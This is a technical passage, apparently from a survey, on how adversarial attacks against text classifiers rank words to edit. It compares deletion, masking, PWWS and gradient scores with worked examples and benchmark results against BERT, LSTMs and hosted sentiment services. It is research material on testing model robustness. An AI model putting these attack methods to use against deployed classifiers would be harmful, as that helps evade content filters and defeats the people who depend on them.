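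With more than two classes, TextFooler's extra term can change the order of the words. Suppose a classifier gives a news story scores of 0.50 for world news, 0.30 for sport and 0.20 for business. Deleting "match" changes these to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, while deleting "minister" changes them to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. "Minister" has the larger plain score, 0.15 against 0.10. However, deleting "match" changes the label to sport, so TextFooler adds sport's gain of 0.15 to the plain score for "match", which brings it to 0.25 and ranks it first. This ranking seems sensible for an untargeted attack, which needs one other class to overtake the original and gains little when the lost confidence is spread over several.

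TextFooler scores every word in the text and only then discards the stop words. Discarding them first would give the same attack with fewer queries.

### Reading up to a word and on from it

Gao and colleagues also proposed scores that delete everything on one side of a word. Their head score compares the text up to and including word $i$ with the text that stops just before it:

$$\text{THS}(x_i) = F(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, x_i) - F(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

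The tail score does the same from the other end:

$$\text{TTS}(x_i) = F(x_i, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n) - F(x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n).$$

The combined score is $\text{THS} + \lambda\,\text{TTS}$, where the attacker chooses the weight $\lambda$.

Take the negative review "the film is not good", and suppose that a classifier has these confidence scores for "negative": 0.50 for an empty text and for "the film is", 0.60 for "the film is not", 0.90 for the full sentence, 0.88 for "not good", and 0.05 for both "good" and "the film is good". The scores of the last two words are then:

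| Score | not | good |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Head | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Tail | 0.83 | −0.45 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 0.93 | −0.15 |

The head score undervalues "not" because the word it negates hasn't appeared yet. The tail score overvalues "good", which looks like praise without "not" before it. Adding the two scores ranks "not" first here, but the errors may not cancel in other cases.

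Each head score measures the change in the classifier's output when the next word is added. The scores for a whole text therefore add up to $F(x)$ minus the score of an empty text, with each change assigned to exactly one word. Deletion scores have no such total. Two words that support the same prediction can both score near zero, while in "not good" the effect of the phrase is counted for both words.

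Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can produce all the head scores in one forward pass, since its state after each word depends only on the words so far. A black-box attacker can't use this shortcut, because they get one result per submitted text and have to send every opening stretch as a separate query. The shortcut also fails on the word-level model that Gao and colleagues attack, because half of that model reads backwards from the last word and would have to start again for each stretch. The combined score needs the closing stretches too, so it takes about $2n$ queries, twice as many as deletion.

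### Weighting removal by the best synonym

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) is the attack by Ren and colleagues that multiplies a weight for reliance on a word by the effect of the word's best substitute. The reliance value, $S_i$, has the same formula as DeepWordBug's Replace-1 score. The effect of the best allowed substitute $w'$ is

$$\Delta P_i^* = \max_{w'} \big[F_y(x) - F_y(x_{i \to w'})\big].$$

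The final score puts the reliance values through a softmax and multiplies:

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*.$$

The sum in the denominator is the same for every word, so the ranking depends only on $e^{S_i}\,\Delta P_i^*$. If we use the deletion scores from the earlier review example as the reliance values, "superb" has $S = 0.40$ and its best synonym lowers confidence by 0.02, which gives $e^{0.40} \times 0.02 \approx 0.03$. "Brisk" has $S = 0.05$ and its best synonym lowers confidence by 0.30, which gives about 0.32. PWWS therefore scores "brisk" more than ten times as high as "superb". Multiplying by $S_i$ directly would have given 0.008 for "superb" and 0.015 for "brisk", a difference of less than a factor of two.

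The exponential keeps the weights positive. Multiplying by $S_i$ itself would push a word with negative reliance to the bottom of the ranking, even if it had a useful synonym. But the exponential also limits the effect of reliance. Since $S_i$ lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible weight is only about 7.4 times the smallest.

Because PWWS tries every synonym in advance, it has already chosen a substitute for each word and needs only one query per replacement as it goes down the ranking. This saving offsets only a small part of the queries it used to try the synonyms.

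### Sentences first, then words

The black-box version of TextBugger ranks sentences first so that it can avoid scoring every word. Li and colleagues reasoned that a few sentences in a review express most of the opinion and the rest describe facts. Their attack splits the text into sentences and submits each one to the classifier separately. It drops any sentence whose label differs from the full text's label and sorts the rest by the classifier's confidence in that label, highest first. Starting with the top sentence, it scores the words by deletion, alters them in order of score, and moves on to the next sentence if the full text's label hasn't changed.

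In a 215-word review with ten sentences of about equal length, an attack that succeeds within the first two sentences would use 10 queries to score sentences and about 43 to score words, compared with 215 for scoring every word. Li and colleagues describe the number of queries as sub-linear in the length of the text. That seems too optimistic, because a text twice as long has about twice as many sentences to submit. Stopping early does save queries, but the reduction is closer to a constant factor.

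The sentence score is computed on one sentence alone, not by removing that sentence from the text, so it measures what the sentence conveys without context. "The sequel has none of these qualities" may look neutral or even positive in isolation, and the attack would then drop it even if it was the main complaint in a negative review.

Li and colleagues tested this attack in 2018 on nine hosted sentiment services and one model that they downloaded. Across the nine services, its success rate averaged about 90% on IMDB reviews (range 66% to 100%) and about 93% on short film reviews (range 87% to 99%). It changed between 1.2% and 8.9% of the words in the IMDB reviews. It succeeded against the downloaded model on 85% of the IMDB reviews and 66% of the short ones.

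DeepWordBug averaged about 49% and 65% against the same services. It picks its edit to each word at random instead of keeping the most damaging one, so the gap doesn't show that scoring sentences first gives a better ranking.

The results also depended on what the services returned. Li and colleagues define their black-box attacker as someone who gets "the prediction or confidence scores", but their algorithm uses the confidence score in every ranking step and to choose each edit, so the attack as written would not have worked on a service that returned only labels. Some of the services were also weak classifiers, and the least accurate got only 54.5% of the short reviews right before any attack. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which said they would fix the problem in their next versions, so the figures describe the services as they were in 2018.

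### Scoring single characters

An attack that edits characters can score each character the same way it would score a word. Against a character-level network, Gao and colleagues treated every character as a token and applied the same four scores. Replace-1 worked much better there than the head and tail scores. Each character requires one query, and the Yelp reviews in their experiments average about 130 words but 697 characters, so scoring characters takes more than five times as many queries as scoring words. Liang and colleagues avoided this by blanking out whole words even when the model they attacked took characters as input.

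Insertions increase the number of positions further. A text of $m$ characters has $m$ places where an attacker can change or delete a character and $m+1$ gaps where they can insert one, or $2m+1$ positions in total. The average Yelp review has 1,395 such positions. With an alphabet of 70 symbols, and deletion as one more option at each position, there are up to 99,045 possible single edits.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) introduces Charmer, an attack that uses a removal score to shorten this list. Charmer puts a space at each position in turn, or a special character if the position already holds a space, and records the change in the loss. It then tries the full alphabet only at the positions with the largest changes. If it tested all 1,395 positions of the Yelp review and kept 20, the first edit would take about 2,800 queries instead of 99,045.

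Replacing the "p" in "superb" with a space splits the word into "su" and "erb", so a subword model receives different tokens for the whole word. Most letters of an influential word will probably get high scores for that reason, so the scores may be more useful for finding the word than for finding the best letter within it.

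## How the two scores are related and when they disagree

Some white-box attacks score words by their gradients instead of removing them one at a time, because a single backward pass scores every token. The two scores agree in simple models, but in others they can rank the same words in opposite orders.

### The gradient as an estimate of removal

Let $F$ be the output that the attacker wants to lower, such as the confidence score or the logit of the predicted label, and let $\nabla_i F$ be its gradient with respect to the embedding $e_i$. Suppose the embedding at position $i$ changes from $e_i$ to $e'$ while every other token stays the same. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

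$$F(x_{i \to e'}) \approx F(x) + (e' - e_i) \cdot \nabla_i F.$$

This treats the network as if its slope at the original text continued unchanged all the way to $e'$. If $F$ is the loss and $e'$ is the embedding of a substitute, the second term is HotFlip's swap score. If $e'$ is the zero vector, rearranging gives

$$F(x) - F(x_{i \to 0}) \approx e_i \cdot \nabla_i F.$$

The left side is a removal score with the zero vector as the neutral token, and the right side is gradient times embedding. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) gets the same product by differentiating with respect to the word's one-hot vector, and describes the result as simulating the word's removal. At least one attack actually removes words this way. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) ranks words by replacing each with an out-of-vocabulary word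 whose embedding is initialized to all zeros. The attack is white-box, so it could have used the gradient instead.

Other kinds of removal need a different estimate. For a mask token with embedding $m$, the estimate is $(e_i - m) \cdot \nabla_i F$, and the attacker only has to look up one more vector. Deletion is harder to estimate because every later token shifts one position earlier. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat deleting a character as a series of swaps, in which each later character in the word replaces the one before it. They add up the estimates for the $N$ swaps and divide the sum by $\sqrt{2N}$, because more swaps make a larger change to the input.

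The norm of the gradient doesn't appear in any of these estimates and only limits how large they can be.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the approximation with an exact formula. They state it for inputs that are single numbers, and for embeddings it becomes

$$F(x) - F(x_{i \to 0}) = e_i \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_i F(x_{i \to \alpha e_i}) \, d\alpha.$$

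The integral is the average gradient as the embedding grows from zero to its full length. Gradient times embedding uses only the gradient at the end of that path, where the word is fully present. The two scores match if the model is linear. Ancona and colleagues found nearly linear behavior in a very shallow sentiment network for IMDB reviews. Each word contributed about the same amount in any context, and all the methods they compared gave equivalent scores.

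Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, replaced removal with the gradient to save time. They first define a word's contribution as the fall in the label's confidence score when the attacker removes the word. If the removal changes the label, they add the new label's confidence to the old label's original confidence instead. They call this calculation time-consuming for texts of several paragraphs, and approximate it with

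$$C(w_k) = -\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_k},$$

where $J$ is the classifier's loss.

They justify the formula by analogy with an attack on images, and it doesn't multiply the gradient by the input. That may not matter in their setting, because they describe the classifier's inputs as word counts. A word that occurs once has an input of 1, so its gradient equals the gradient times the input. If they differentiated with respect to those counts, their formula gives the Taylor estimate of how much removing that word raises the loss.

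All these estimates also depend on what counts as a missing word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is a survey of methods that divide a prediction among the parts of an input. Sarpong and Commey argue that every such method makes assumptions. They say five choices define a method, including the reference input, which represents missing words. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But two scores can disagree even when they share a reference, as a small example can show.

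### A saturated word

Suppose a sentiment classifier looks for just three words. Let $s$, $b$ and $e$ be 1 if "superb", "brilliant" and "enjoyable" are present, and 0 if they are absent. The logit for the positive class is

$$z = -1 + 2\tanh\big(3(s + b)\big) + 0.8\,e,$$

and the confidence score is the sigmoid of the logit, $p = 1/(1 + \exp(-z))$. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off just below 1, so strong praise counts only up to a limit, and one such word almost reaches it. Each variable works as a one-number embedding whose zero vector means that the word is missing. Deleting a word is therefore the same as occluding it with zero, and for a word that is present, gradient times embedding is just the gradient.

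A review that contains "superb" and "enjoyable" but not "brilliant" gets a confidence score of 0.857. These are the scores for its two words:

| | superb | enjoyable |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after removal | 0.450 | 0.729 |
| Removal score | 0.407 | 0.128 |
| Fall in the logit on removal | 1.990 | 0.800 |
| Gradient of the logit | 0.059 | 0.800 |

Removing "superb" changes the label to negative and removing "enjoyable" doesn't, even though the gradient for "enjoyable" is more than thirteen times as large. An attacker who deletes the words with the largest gradients first would need two deletions to change the label, instead of the one needed when using removal scores.

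The slope of the logit with respect to $s$ is 6 at $s = 0$, about 1.08 halfway, and 0.059 at $s = 1$. Its average over the path is 1.990, which equals the drop in the logit when "superb" is removed. The gradient at $s = 1$ underestimates this drop by a factor of 34. For "enjoyable", the gradient equals the drop because the logit is linear in $e$.

The sigmoid also levels off, but this doesn't affect the gradient ranking. By the chain rule,

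$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial s}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial e} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial e}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.12 at a confidence of 0.857 and 0.001 at 0.999, but it is the same for every word in the text, so it shrinks all the gradients without changing their order. The removal ranking also stays the same, because a lower logit always gives a lower confidence score. If the classifier rounds its scores to two decimal places, however, several different removals might all return 1.00, and their order would be lost. The tanh function does change the gradient ranking, because it shrinks the gradient for "superb" but not the one for "enjoyable".

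*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports this kind of internal saturation in a real network, the image classifier Inception, both in the scores before the softmax and in the intermediate layers. It also suggests that the gradients of important features become small only once the network has learned those features well. If the same is true of text classifiers, the words a classifier relies on most would also be the most likely to have misleadingly small gradients.

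Recurrent text models contain tanh and sigmoid functions in their inner layers. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested gradient scores on recurrent networks that follow known rules. Three versions of a counting network gave qualitatively different gradient-based scores for the same input, even though the scaling factor that controls saturation differed by less than 0.001 between them.

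Some evidence suggests that the two scores often agree. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used gradient times embedding instead of removal throughout their experiments, because they found it selected the same words as exhaustive removal. But they were looking for the least important word at each step, and agreement at the bottom of a ranking doesn't imply agreement at the top. The scores also can't agree for every model. In the example above, "superb" has the smaller gradient but is the more important of the two words.

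### Redundant words

Now suppose the review also contains "brilliant". Its confidence score rises only to 0.858. Removing either "superb" or "brilliant" lowers the score by 0.001, because either word alone brings the tanh function close to its limit. Removing "enjoyable" lowers it by 0.127. The gradients give the same ranking, with 0.8 for "enjoyable" and about 0.00015 for each of the other two. But removing both "superb" and "brilliant" lowers the confidence score to 0.450 and changes the label.

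Both scores therefore rank the two decisive words last. An attacker who deletes words in that order has to delete all three before the label changes, although deleting only the two decisive words would have been enough.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives an even simpler case, a network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to zero doesn't change the output, and both gradients are also zero. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows algebraically why removal doesn't help here. Written as a Taylor series, the removal score contains every power of the removed feature but no term that combines it with another feature, because the other features stay fixed.

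Rescoring the words after each change can help. Once "superb" is removed, the removal score of "brilliant" rises from 0.001 to 0.407, which puts it first. Its gradient rises too, but only to 0.059, so a gradient ranking would still put "enjoyable" ahead. The attacker also has to remove either "superb" or "brilliant" before rescoring reveals the other's effect. If they start with "enjoyable", which both rankings put first, the new removal scores of "superb" and "brilliant" are still only about 0.002 each.

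Feng and colleagues found that importance can shift just as sharply in real models. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a question and rescored each remaining word by the effect of removing it. In one example, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. They describe this as second-order sensitivity. Removing a word may barely change the prediction but greatly change the importance of the other words.

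Ancona and colleagues tested how well features' individual scores predict the effect of removing several features together. They removed random sets of features from images and texts, and compared the change in output with the sum of the individual scores. In every experiment, the correlation for occlusion fell steadily as the sets grew. They conclude that occlusion is best at finding the few most important features. Occlusion therefore suits an attack that changes about three words, as TextFooler does in short film reviews, better than one that changes thirteen.

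### Removing a word and replacing it

The word with the highest removal score may have no useful synonym, as the earlier example of "superb" and "brisk" showed. The swap score can detect such cases. Suppose the only allowed swaps in the earlier review with "superb" and "enjoyable" are "magnificent" for "superb", which lowers $s$ from 1 to 0.9, and "watchable" for "enjoyable", which lowers $e$ from 1 to 0.25.

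| | superb → magnificent | enjoyable → watchable |
|---|---|---|
| Removal score of the original word | 0.407 | 0.128 |
| Fall in the logit estimated from the gradient | 0.006 | 0.600 |
| Actual fall in the logit | 0.008 | 0.600 |
| Confidence after the swap | 0.856 | 0.767 |

Ranking words by removal puts "superb" first, but the only available swap for it has almost no effect. The swap score correctly ranks "enjoyable" higher. It uses the same gradient that was wrong about removal by a factor of 34, but it underestimates the effect of replacing "superb" with "magnificent" by only about a quarter, because the two words are close and the slope changes little between them.

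The swap score is just as unreliable as gradient times embedding when the step is long. If the allowed substitute for "superb" were "decent", with $s = 0.2$, the gradient would predict a fall of 0.047 in the logit. The actual fall would be 0.916, more than the fall from swapping in "watchable", so the removal ranking would now be right and the swap score wrong.

Ancona and colleagues draw a related distinction between local scores, which describe the effect of a tiny change to the input, and global scores, which describe a feature's whole contribution compared with a baseline. In their example, a person's capital in ten years will be $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. With \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second, the first contributes \$105,000 of the total and the second \$10,000, but an extra dollar in the second adds almost ten times as much as an extra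 dollar in the first. They recommend global scores for explaining an output and local scores for working out how to change it, as in adversarial perturbations. This is good advice for images, where the attacker can make the changes as small as they like, but in text it depends on how close the substitutes are to the original words.

An attacker can avoid the problem by testing the substitutes, as in PWWS and *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021). *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) ranks words by the effect of their synonyms multiplied by an attention score. Li and Yang learn from earlier queries which words are worth changing, but use ordinary deletion scores at the start of an attack, when there are no earlier queries.

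Sometimes the attacker wants to remove a word. Samanta and Mehta delete a word if it is an adverb with a high score, since they reason that a sentence usually stays grammatical without it. For those adverbs, the removal score is the exact effect of the attack. For other words, they first pick the word to replace and then the replacement whose own contribution is lowest, which can miss the best swap.

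### Inputs unlike the training data

A review with a word deleted or replaced by a mask token is unlike the text the classifier was trained on, so the classifier's output may reflect the oddness of the input as well as the loss of the word.

Feng and colleagues showed that classifiers can behave strangely on incomplete texts. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word with the lowest gradient-times-embedding score as long as the prediction stays the same, using beam search to find the shortest result. They applied it to reading comprehension, questions about images, and entailment, where they reduced only the second sentence, the hypothesis. The entailment hypotheses shrank to an average of 1.5 words. In one example, the first sentence describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The classifier labelled the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction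 with confidence 0.977, and gave the single word "dancing" the same label with confidence 0.706.

They then asked crowd workers to label 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly, in either the full or the reduced version. These are the workers' results for entailment:

| Correct label | Accuracy, full hypothesis | Accuracy, reduced hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
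| Neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |

The classifier's accuracy on the same reduced examples was 100%, because the method keeps the prediction fixed. When workers compared the reduced hypotheses with versions shortened to the same length by removing words at random, they preferred the reduced ones only 42% to 51% of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced inputs lack the information to support any label, and that the models are overconfident. The entailment examples support these conclusions best. For contradictions, people were still right well over a third of the time, although they may have chosen "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis made no sense.

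*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why this is a problem for someone who wants to understand a model. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model has learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative and scores each word by replacing it with the mask token. Every score compares the model's output for the word with its output for a lone mask token, an input that never appeared in training. The output for the mask token depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random seed, so the scores do too.

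To find out which ways of removing tokens disrupt a model least, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, a model of similar design, with ten random seeds each on film-review sentences and on entailment. They chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, removed them in five ways, and measured the loss of accuracy. They removed the same tokens each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the method of removal. Using the mask token and blocking the model's attention to the missing tokens both reduced accuracy relatively little. With BERT on film reviews, the zero vector lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. With RoBERTa on the same data, deletion lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

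Gradient times embedding estimates how the model's output would change if a word's embedding were replaced with the zero vector. Even a perfect estimate would describe the model's response to an unusually disruptive input, so the estimate that uses the mask token's embedding may be the better choice for BERT.

Training can remove most of these differences. Hase and colleagues added to the training data a copy of each text with most of its tokens removed. This raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on complete ones by an average of 0.7 points.

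In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) examined how masking words changes a model's internal representation of a text. Using eight classifiers, a BERT and a RoBERTa model for each of four datasets, they replaced the most important tokens one by one with the unknown-word token until the label changed. Masking two tokens moved the representations of film-review sentences, which averaged about 12 tokens, far away from those of ordinary reviews, but made little difference in a dataset of online comments that averaged 97 tokens. These distances come from a two-dimensional projection, which can exaggerate gaps, but comparing the vectors directly also showed the texts moving away as more tokens were masked.

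For about 35% of the film-review sentences, the label never changed, no matter how many tokens Crothers and colleagues masked. In one of these, "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the positive score from 99.1% to 71.7%. Masking "the" and "and" as well, leaving only "words", raised it to 94.8%. This classifier evidently tends to predict "positive" when almost every word is masked.

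Much of this matters less to an attacker than to someone explaining the model. Hase and colleagues point out that when a single trained model's confidence falls, it is unambiguously because the input changed. Training with another random seed might have produced a model whose confidence fell by a different amount, but the attacker isn't attacking that model. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" can't be answered without "Broncos", because the passage describes two teams. Yet removing the word left the model's confidence at about 0.9, so the word's removal score was close to zero. That score is absurd as an account of what the question means, but an attacker can correctly infer from it that this model was barely using the word.

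Attackers also remove far less of the text than these experiments did. They score words by removing one at a time, which is about 8% of a 12-word review and less than 0.5% of a 215-word one. Hase and colleagues removed at least 20% of the text in their experiment.

The odd input can still mislead an attacker who plans to use synonyms. If every gap lowers the confidence score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. But deleting a verb may wreck a sentence that would read well without one of its adjectives, so the verb could rank high even if none of its synonyms would affect the classifier. Crothers and colleagues show a news story where the gap did predict the effect of a synonym. Masking "vote" changed the label from world news to business, and so did replacing it with "election". We can't tell from one example how often this happens.

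The random seed matters again if the attacker scores the words on a surrogate, since two models could respond differently to the same gap in the text. Feng and colleagues found some evidence that models partly share these responses. They gave 150 reduced entailment examples from one model to another with a different architecture, and the second model made the same prediction 81.3% of the time.

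## Measured comparisons of the two scores

Published attacks usually differ in their substitutes and similarity rules as well as in how they rank words, so it is hard to judge the rankings from their success rates. To avoid this problem, Yoo and colleagues ran their benchmark on the same texts with the same substitutes and constraints. For the ranked search, they changed only the order in which it visited the words.

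### One attack with five rankings

One comparison included two removal scores, one that replaces the word with an unknown-word token and one that deletes it. It also included the PWWS score, which accounts for each word's best substitute, and the norm of the gradient. The baseline was the same attack with the words in random order.

The victim models were BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Both classified Yelp reviews and MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews. BERT also classified SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled for entailment. Yoo and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR, using three search spaces:

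- Counter-fitted neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word. The altered text also needed a BERTScore of at least 0.9. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by comparing the vectors that BERT computes for their tokens.
- Substitutes from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings down into small units, with the same BERTScore limit.
- Synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, with a Universal Sentence Encoder similarity of at least 0.9.

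In all three, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word. The attack never changed stop words, and it could change any other word only once. These are the results for BERT with HowNet substitutes, with plain greedy search (which doesn't rank the words) in the last row:

| Order of words | Yelp success | Yelp queries | MR success | MR queries | SNLI success | SNLI queries |
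|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 92.3% | 344 | 53.6% | 58 | 85.1% | 47 |
| Deletion | 91.9% | 364 | 53.6% | 59 | 84.8% | 47 |
| PWWS | 95.1% | 1,300 | 73.6% | 205 | 86.9% | 116 |
| Gradient norm | 77.6% | 189 | 56.6% | 46 | 68.4% | 25 |
| Random | 72.3% | 279 | 48.8% | 49 | 82.6% | 30 |
| Plain greedy search | 93.2% | 3,668 | 78.6% | 214 | 87.3% | 77 |

On Yelp, both removal rankings beat the gradient's success rate by more than 14 points, while the gradient beat random order by only about 5. On MR, the gradient led removal by 3 points, or 15 texts out of 500. Sampling error alone gives each of those success rates a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the lead may be due to chance.

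The gap between PWWS and the other rankings is much larger on MR. Removal and the gradient improved on random order by 5 to 8 points, and PWWS improved on it by 25. Knowing which words had a damaging substitute evidently helped a lot on these short texts. But PWWS used 205 queries to find those words, and plain greedy search succeeded more often with only 214.

Yoo and colleagues report that removal does at least as well as the gradient in 12 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space. That count is right for the unknown-word token, if we include two ties. Deletion equals or beats the gradient in only 9. The count also treats a lead of half a point the same as a lead of 15. This table shows the success rate with the unknown-word token minus the success rate with the gradient, in percentage points:

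| Model and dataset | Counter-fitted | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 0.0 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| BERT, MR | −2.0 | −3.0 | 2.2 |
| BERT, SNLI | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.4 |
| LSTM, Yelp | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| LSTM, MR | 0.4 | 4.4 | −0.8 |

Without HowNet, the success rates of the two rankings never differ by more than 2.2 points. The evidence that removal achieves a higher success rate therefore comes from four HowNet comparisons, and the gradient did slightly better on one dataset with HowNet.

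Ranking words by removal also led to a smaller share of words being changed than ranking them by gradient. Yoo and colleagues computed this share only on texts that every search method attacked successfully, which makes the figures comparable. On Yelp with BERT and HowNet, the attack changed 4.73% of the words when it ranked them using the unknown-word token, 5.58% when it used the gradient, and 7.46% when the order was random. Against BERT, the gradient order changed fewer words than random order in all nine combinations, so the gradient norm carries some information about which words to change.

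The benchmark tests only one gradient score, TextAttack's norm of the averaged subword gradients. Gradient times embedding might have done better, because it approximates removal and, like removal, ranks words that oppose the label last. Ranking each word by its best HotFlip swap score, as a white-box counterpart to PWWS, might have done better still. The results are therefore evidence against the gradient norm but not against gradient scores in general.

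### What a query count leaves out

The gradient rankings use far fewer queries. On Yelp with BERT and counter-fitted substitutes, the attack averaged 187 queries when it ranked words with the unknown-word token and 55 when it used the gradient. The difference of 132 is about the number of words in an average Yelp review, as we would expect if almost all the extra queries went to scoring each word once.

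The gradient has an advantage when the attacker can make very few queries. An attacker limited to 100 queries can't finish scoring a 130-word review by removal, but can start changing words immediately in gradient or random order. When Yoo and colleagues varied the query limit, the gradient and random orders did better than removal at the smallest limits, but removal beat random order at all larger ones.

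The averages cover only successful attacks. On Yelp with HowNet, the gradient's average of 189 queries leaves out the 22.4% of reviews where the attack failed. Removal succeeded on more reviews, so its average of 344 probably includes many of those harder ones. The difference between the averages therefore partly reflects which reviews they cover.

The query count also leaves out the gradient computation. In TextAttack's code, the copies with a word removed go through the routine that counts queries, but the gradient ranking calls the model directly. The uncounted forward and backward pass takes about as much compute as two or three queries. That is little compared with 189 queries, but the whole attack averaged only 5 on SNLI with counter-fitted substitutes.

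The query count doesn't reflect the difference in access either. An attacker who can compute the victim model's gradients usually has a copy of its parameters, and can query that copy as often as their hardware allows without being charged or noticed. For this attacker, fewer queries only save computing time, which is useful when generating adversarial examples in bulk for training. An attacker who pays for each query to a hosted classifier would benefit more from the gradient's low query count, but usually can't compute the gradient.

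Ranking words doesn't always save queries. On SNLI with counter-fitted substitutes, plain greedy search averaged 7 queries and succeeded on 19.8% of texts. The search that ranked words by replacing each with the unknown-word token averaged 22 queries and succeeded on 19.3%. There were so few substitutes that scoring the words took more queries than trying every swap.

### Why the gradient did worse than random on SNLI

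The strangest result is the gradient's 68.4% success rate on SNLI with HowNet, 14 points below random order. A useless ranking should do about as well as random order, so the gradient must be systematically putting the wrong words first, at least on some texts. Yoo and colleagues don't explain it. The explanations below are conjectures that their experiments don't test.

The BERTScore limit could explain how a bad order lowers the success rate. The attack compares each altered text with the original, so every swap uses up some of the permitted difference. Yoo and colleagues describe a search that makes the best available swap at each word until the label changes, but they don't say that a swap must lower the confidence score. If the ranking starts with words whose substitutes change the meaning a lot and the classifier's output only a little, the attack may reach the limit before it makes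 the useful swaps.

One result on the SNLI texts that every method successfully attacked is consistent with this explanation. The gradient order changed fewer words than random order (5.90% against 6.19%) but left the texts less similar to the originals (0.881 against 0.884). But these differences are tiny, and the same limit applied on Yelp and MR, where the gradient order beat random order.

SNLI is the only dataset of the three with two sentences per input. Perhaps the gradient tends to rank most of one sentence's words above the other's. The attack would then use up the permitted difference on one sentence before reaching the other, while a random order would mix words from both.

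Other explanations seem less likely:

- The norm ignores whether a word supports the label or opposes it, but this is equally true on Yelp and MR.
- Averaging subword gradients can make them cancel, but SNLI's sentences mostly use common words, which BERT keeps whole.
- A software error could have matched gradients to the wrong words in a two-sentence input. That would scramble the ranking, and a scrambled ranking should perform about as well as a random one.

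The pseudocode suggests another possibility, though the experiments probably didn't follow it literally. As written, it ends the ranked search at the first word with no allowed substitute, so any ranking that put a stop word near the top would fail early. But on Yelp with BERT and HowNet, the random order changed 7.46% of the words, or about ten in a 130-word review. Stop words make up nearly half of ordinary English text, so a search in random order would almost always reach one before making ten changes.

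Rerunning the attack without the BERTScore limit would test the first explanation. If the limit is responsible, the gradient's success rate should rise to match the others.

### When the order hardly matters

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, compared attacks on BERT with and without constraints, using MR, SNLI and counter-fitted substitutes. Their constrained setting matched the counter-fitted search space in the earlier benchmark. In the unconstrained setting, the attack could use any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours. These are their results for ranking with the unknown-word token and for random order:

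| | MR, ranked | MR, random order | SNLI, ranked | SNLI, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained: success | 17.8% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 18.3% |
| Constrained: queries | 30.1 | 12.5 | 26.2 | 5.0 |
| Constrained: words changed | 11.8% | 12.9% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Unconstrained: success | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Unconstrained: queries | 153.8 | 172.8 | 84.9 | 85.9 |
| Unconstrained: words changed | 16.6% | 20.2% | 6.5% | 8.7% |

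With constraints, ranking raised the success rate by about one point and at least doubled the number of queries. Berger and colleagues explain this by counting the substitutes. The counter-fitted embedding space contains 65,713 tokens, and at a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more a token has an average of only 0.72 neighbours. Tokens with any neighbours at all have an average of 2.63, which means that about 73% have none. The BERTScore and part-of-speech rules then remove some of the remaining candidates. (These averages are over the vocabulary, so the words in a typical review may have more neighbours or fewer.)

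Suppose only five words in a 20-word review have substitutes, with three each. The ranked search then tries at most 15 swaps, involving the same five words whatever their order. Order can still affect the result if one swap changes the effect of another or uses up the permitted difference from the original text, but with so few words there are few opportunities for either.

Berger and colleagues also tried an attack that chose its swaps without scores. It visited the words in random order and tried one random allowed substitute for each, keeping the substitute if it lowered the classifier's confidence. This succeeded on 11.5% of the MR reviews with an average of 5.4 queries. Choosing the most distant allowed neighbour instead of a random one raised the success rate to 12.3%. The most successful search of any kind, a population-based method that needed much more computation, reached only 22.0%,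 so even a good ranking could improve little on random order.

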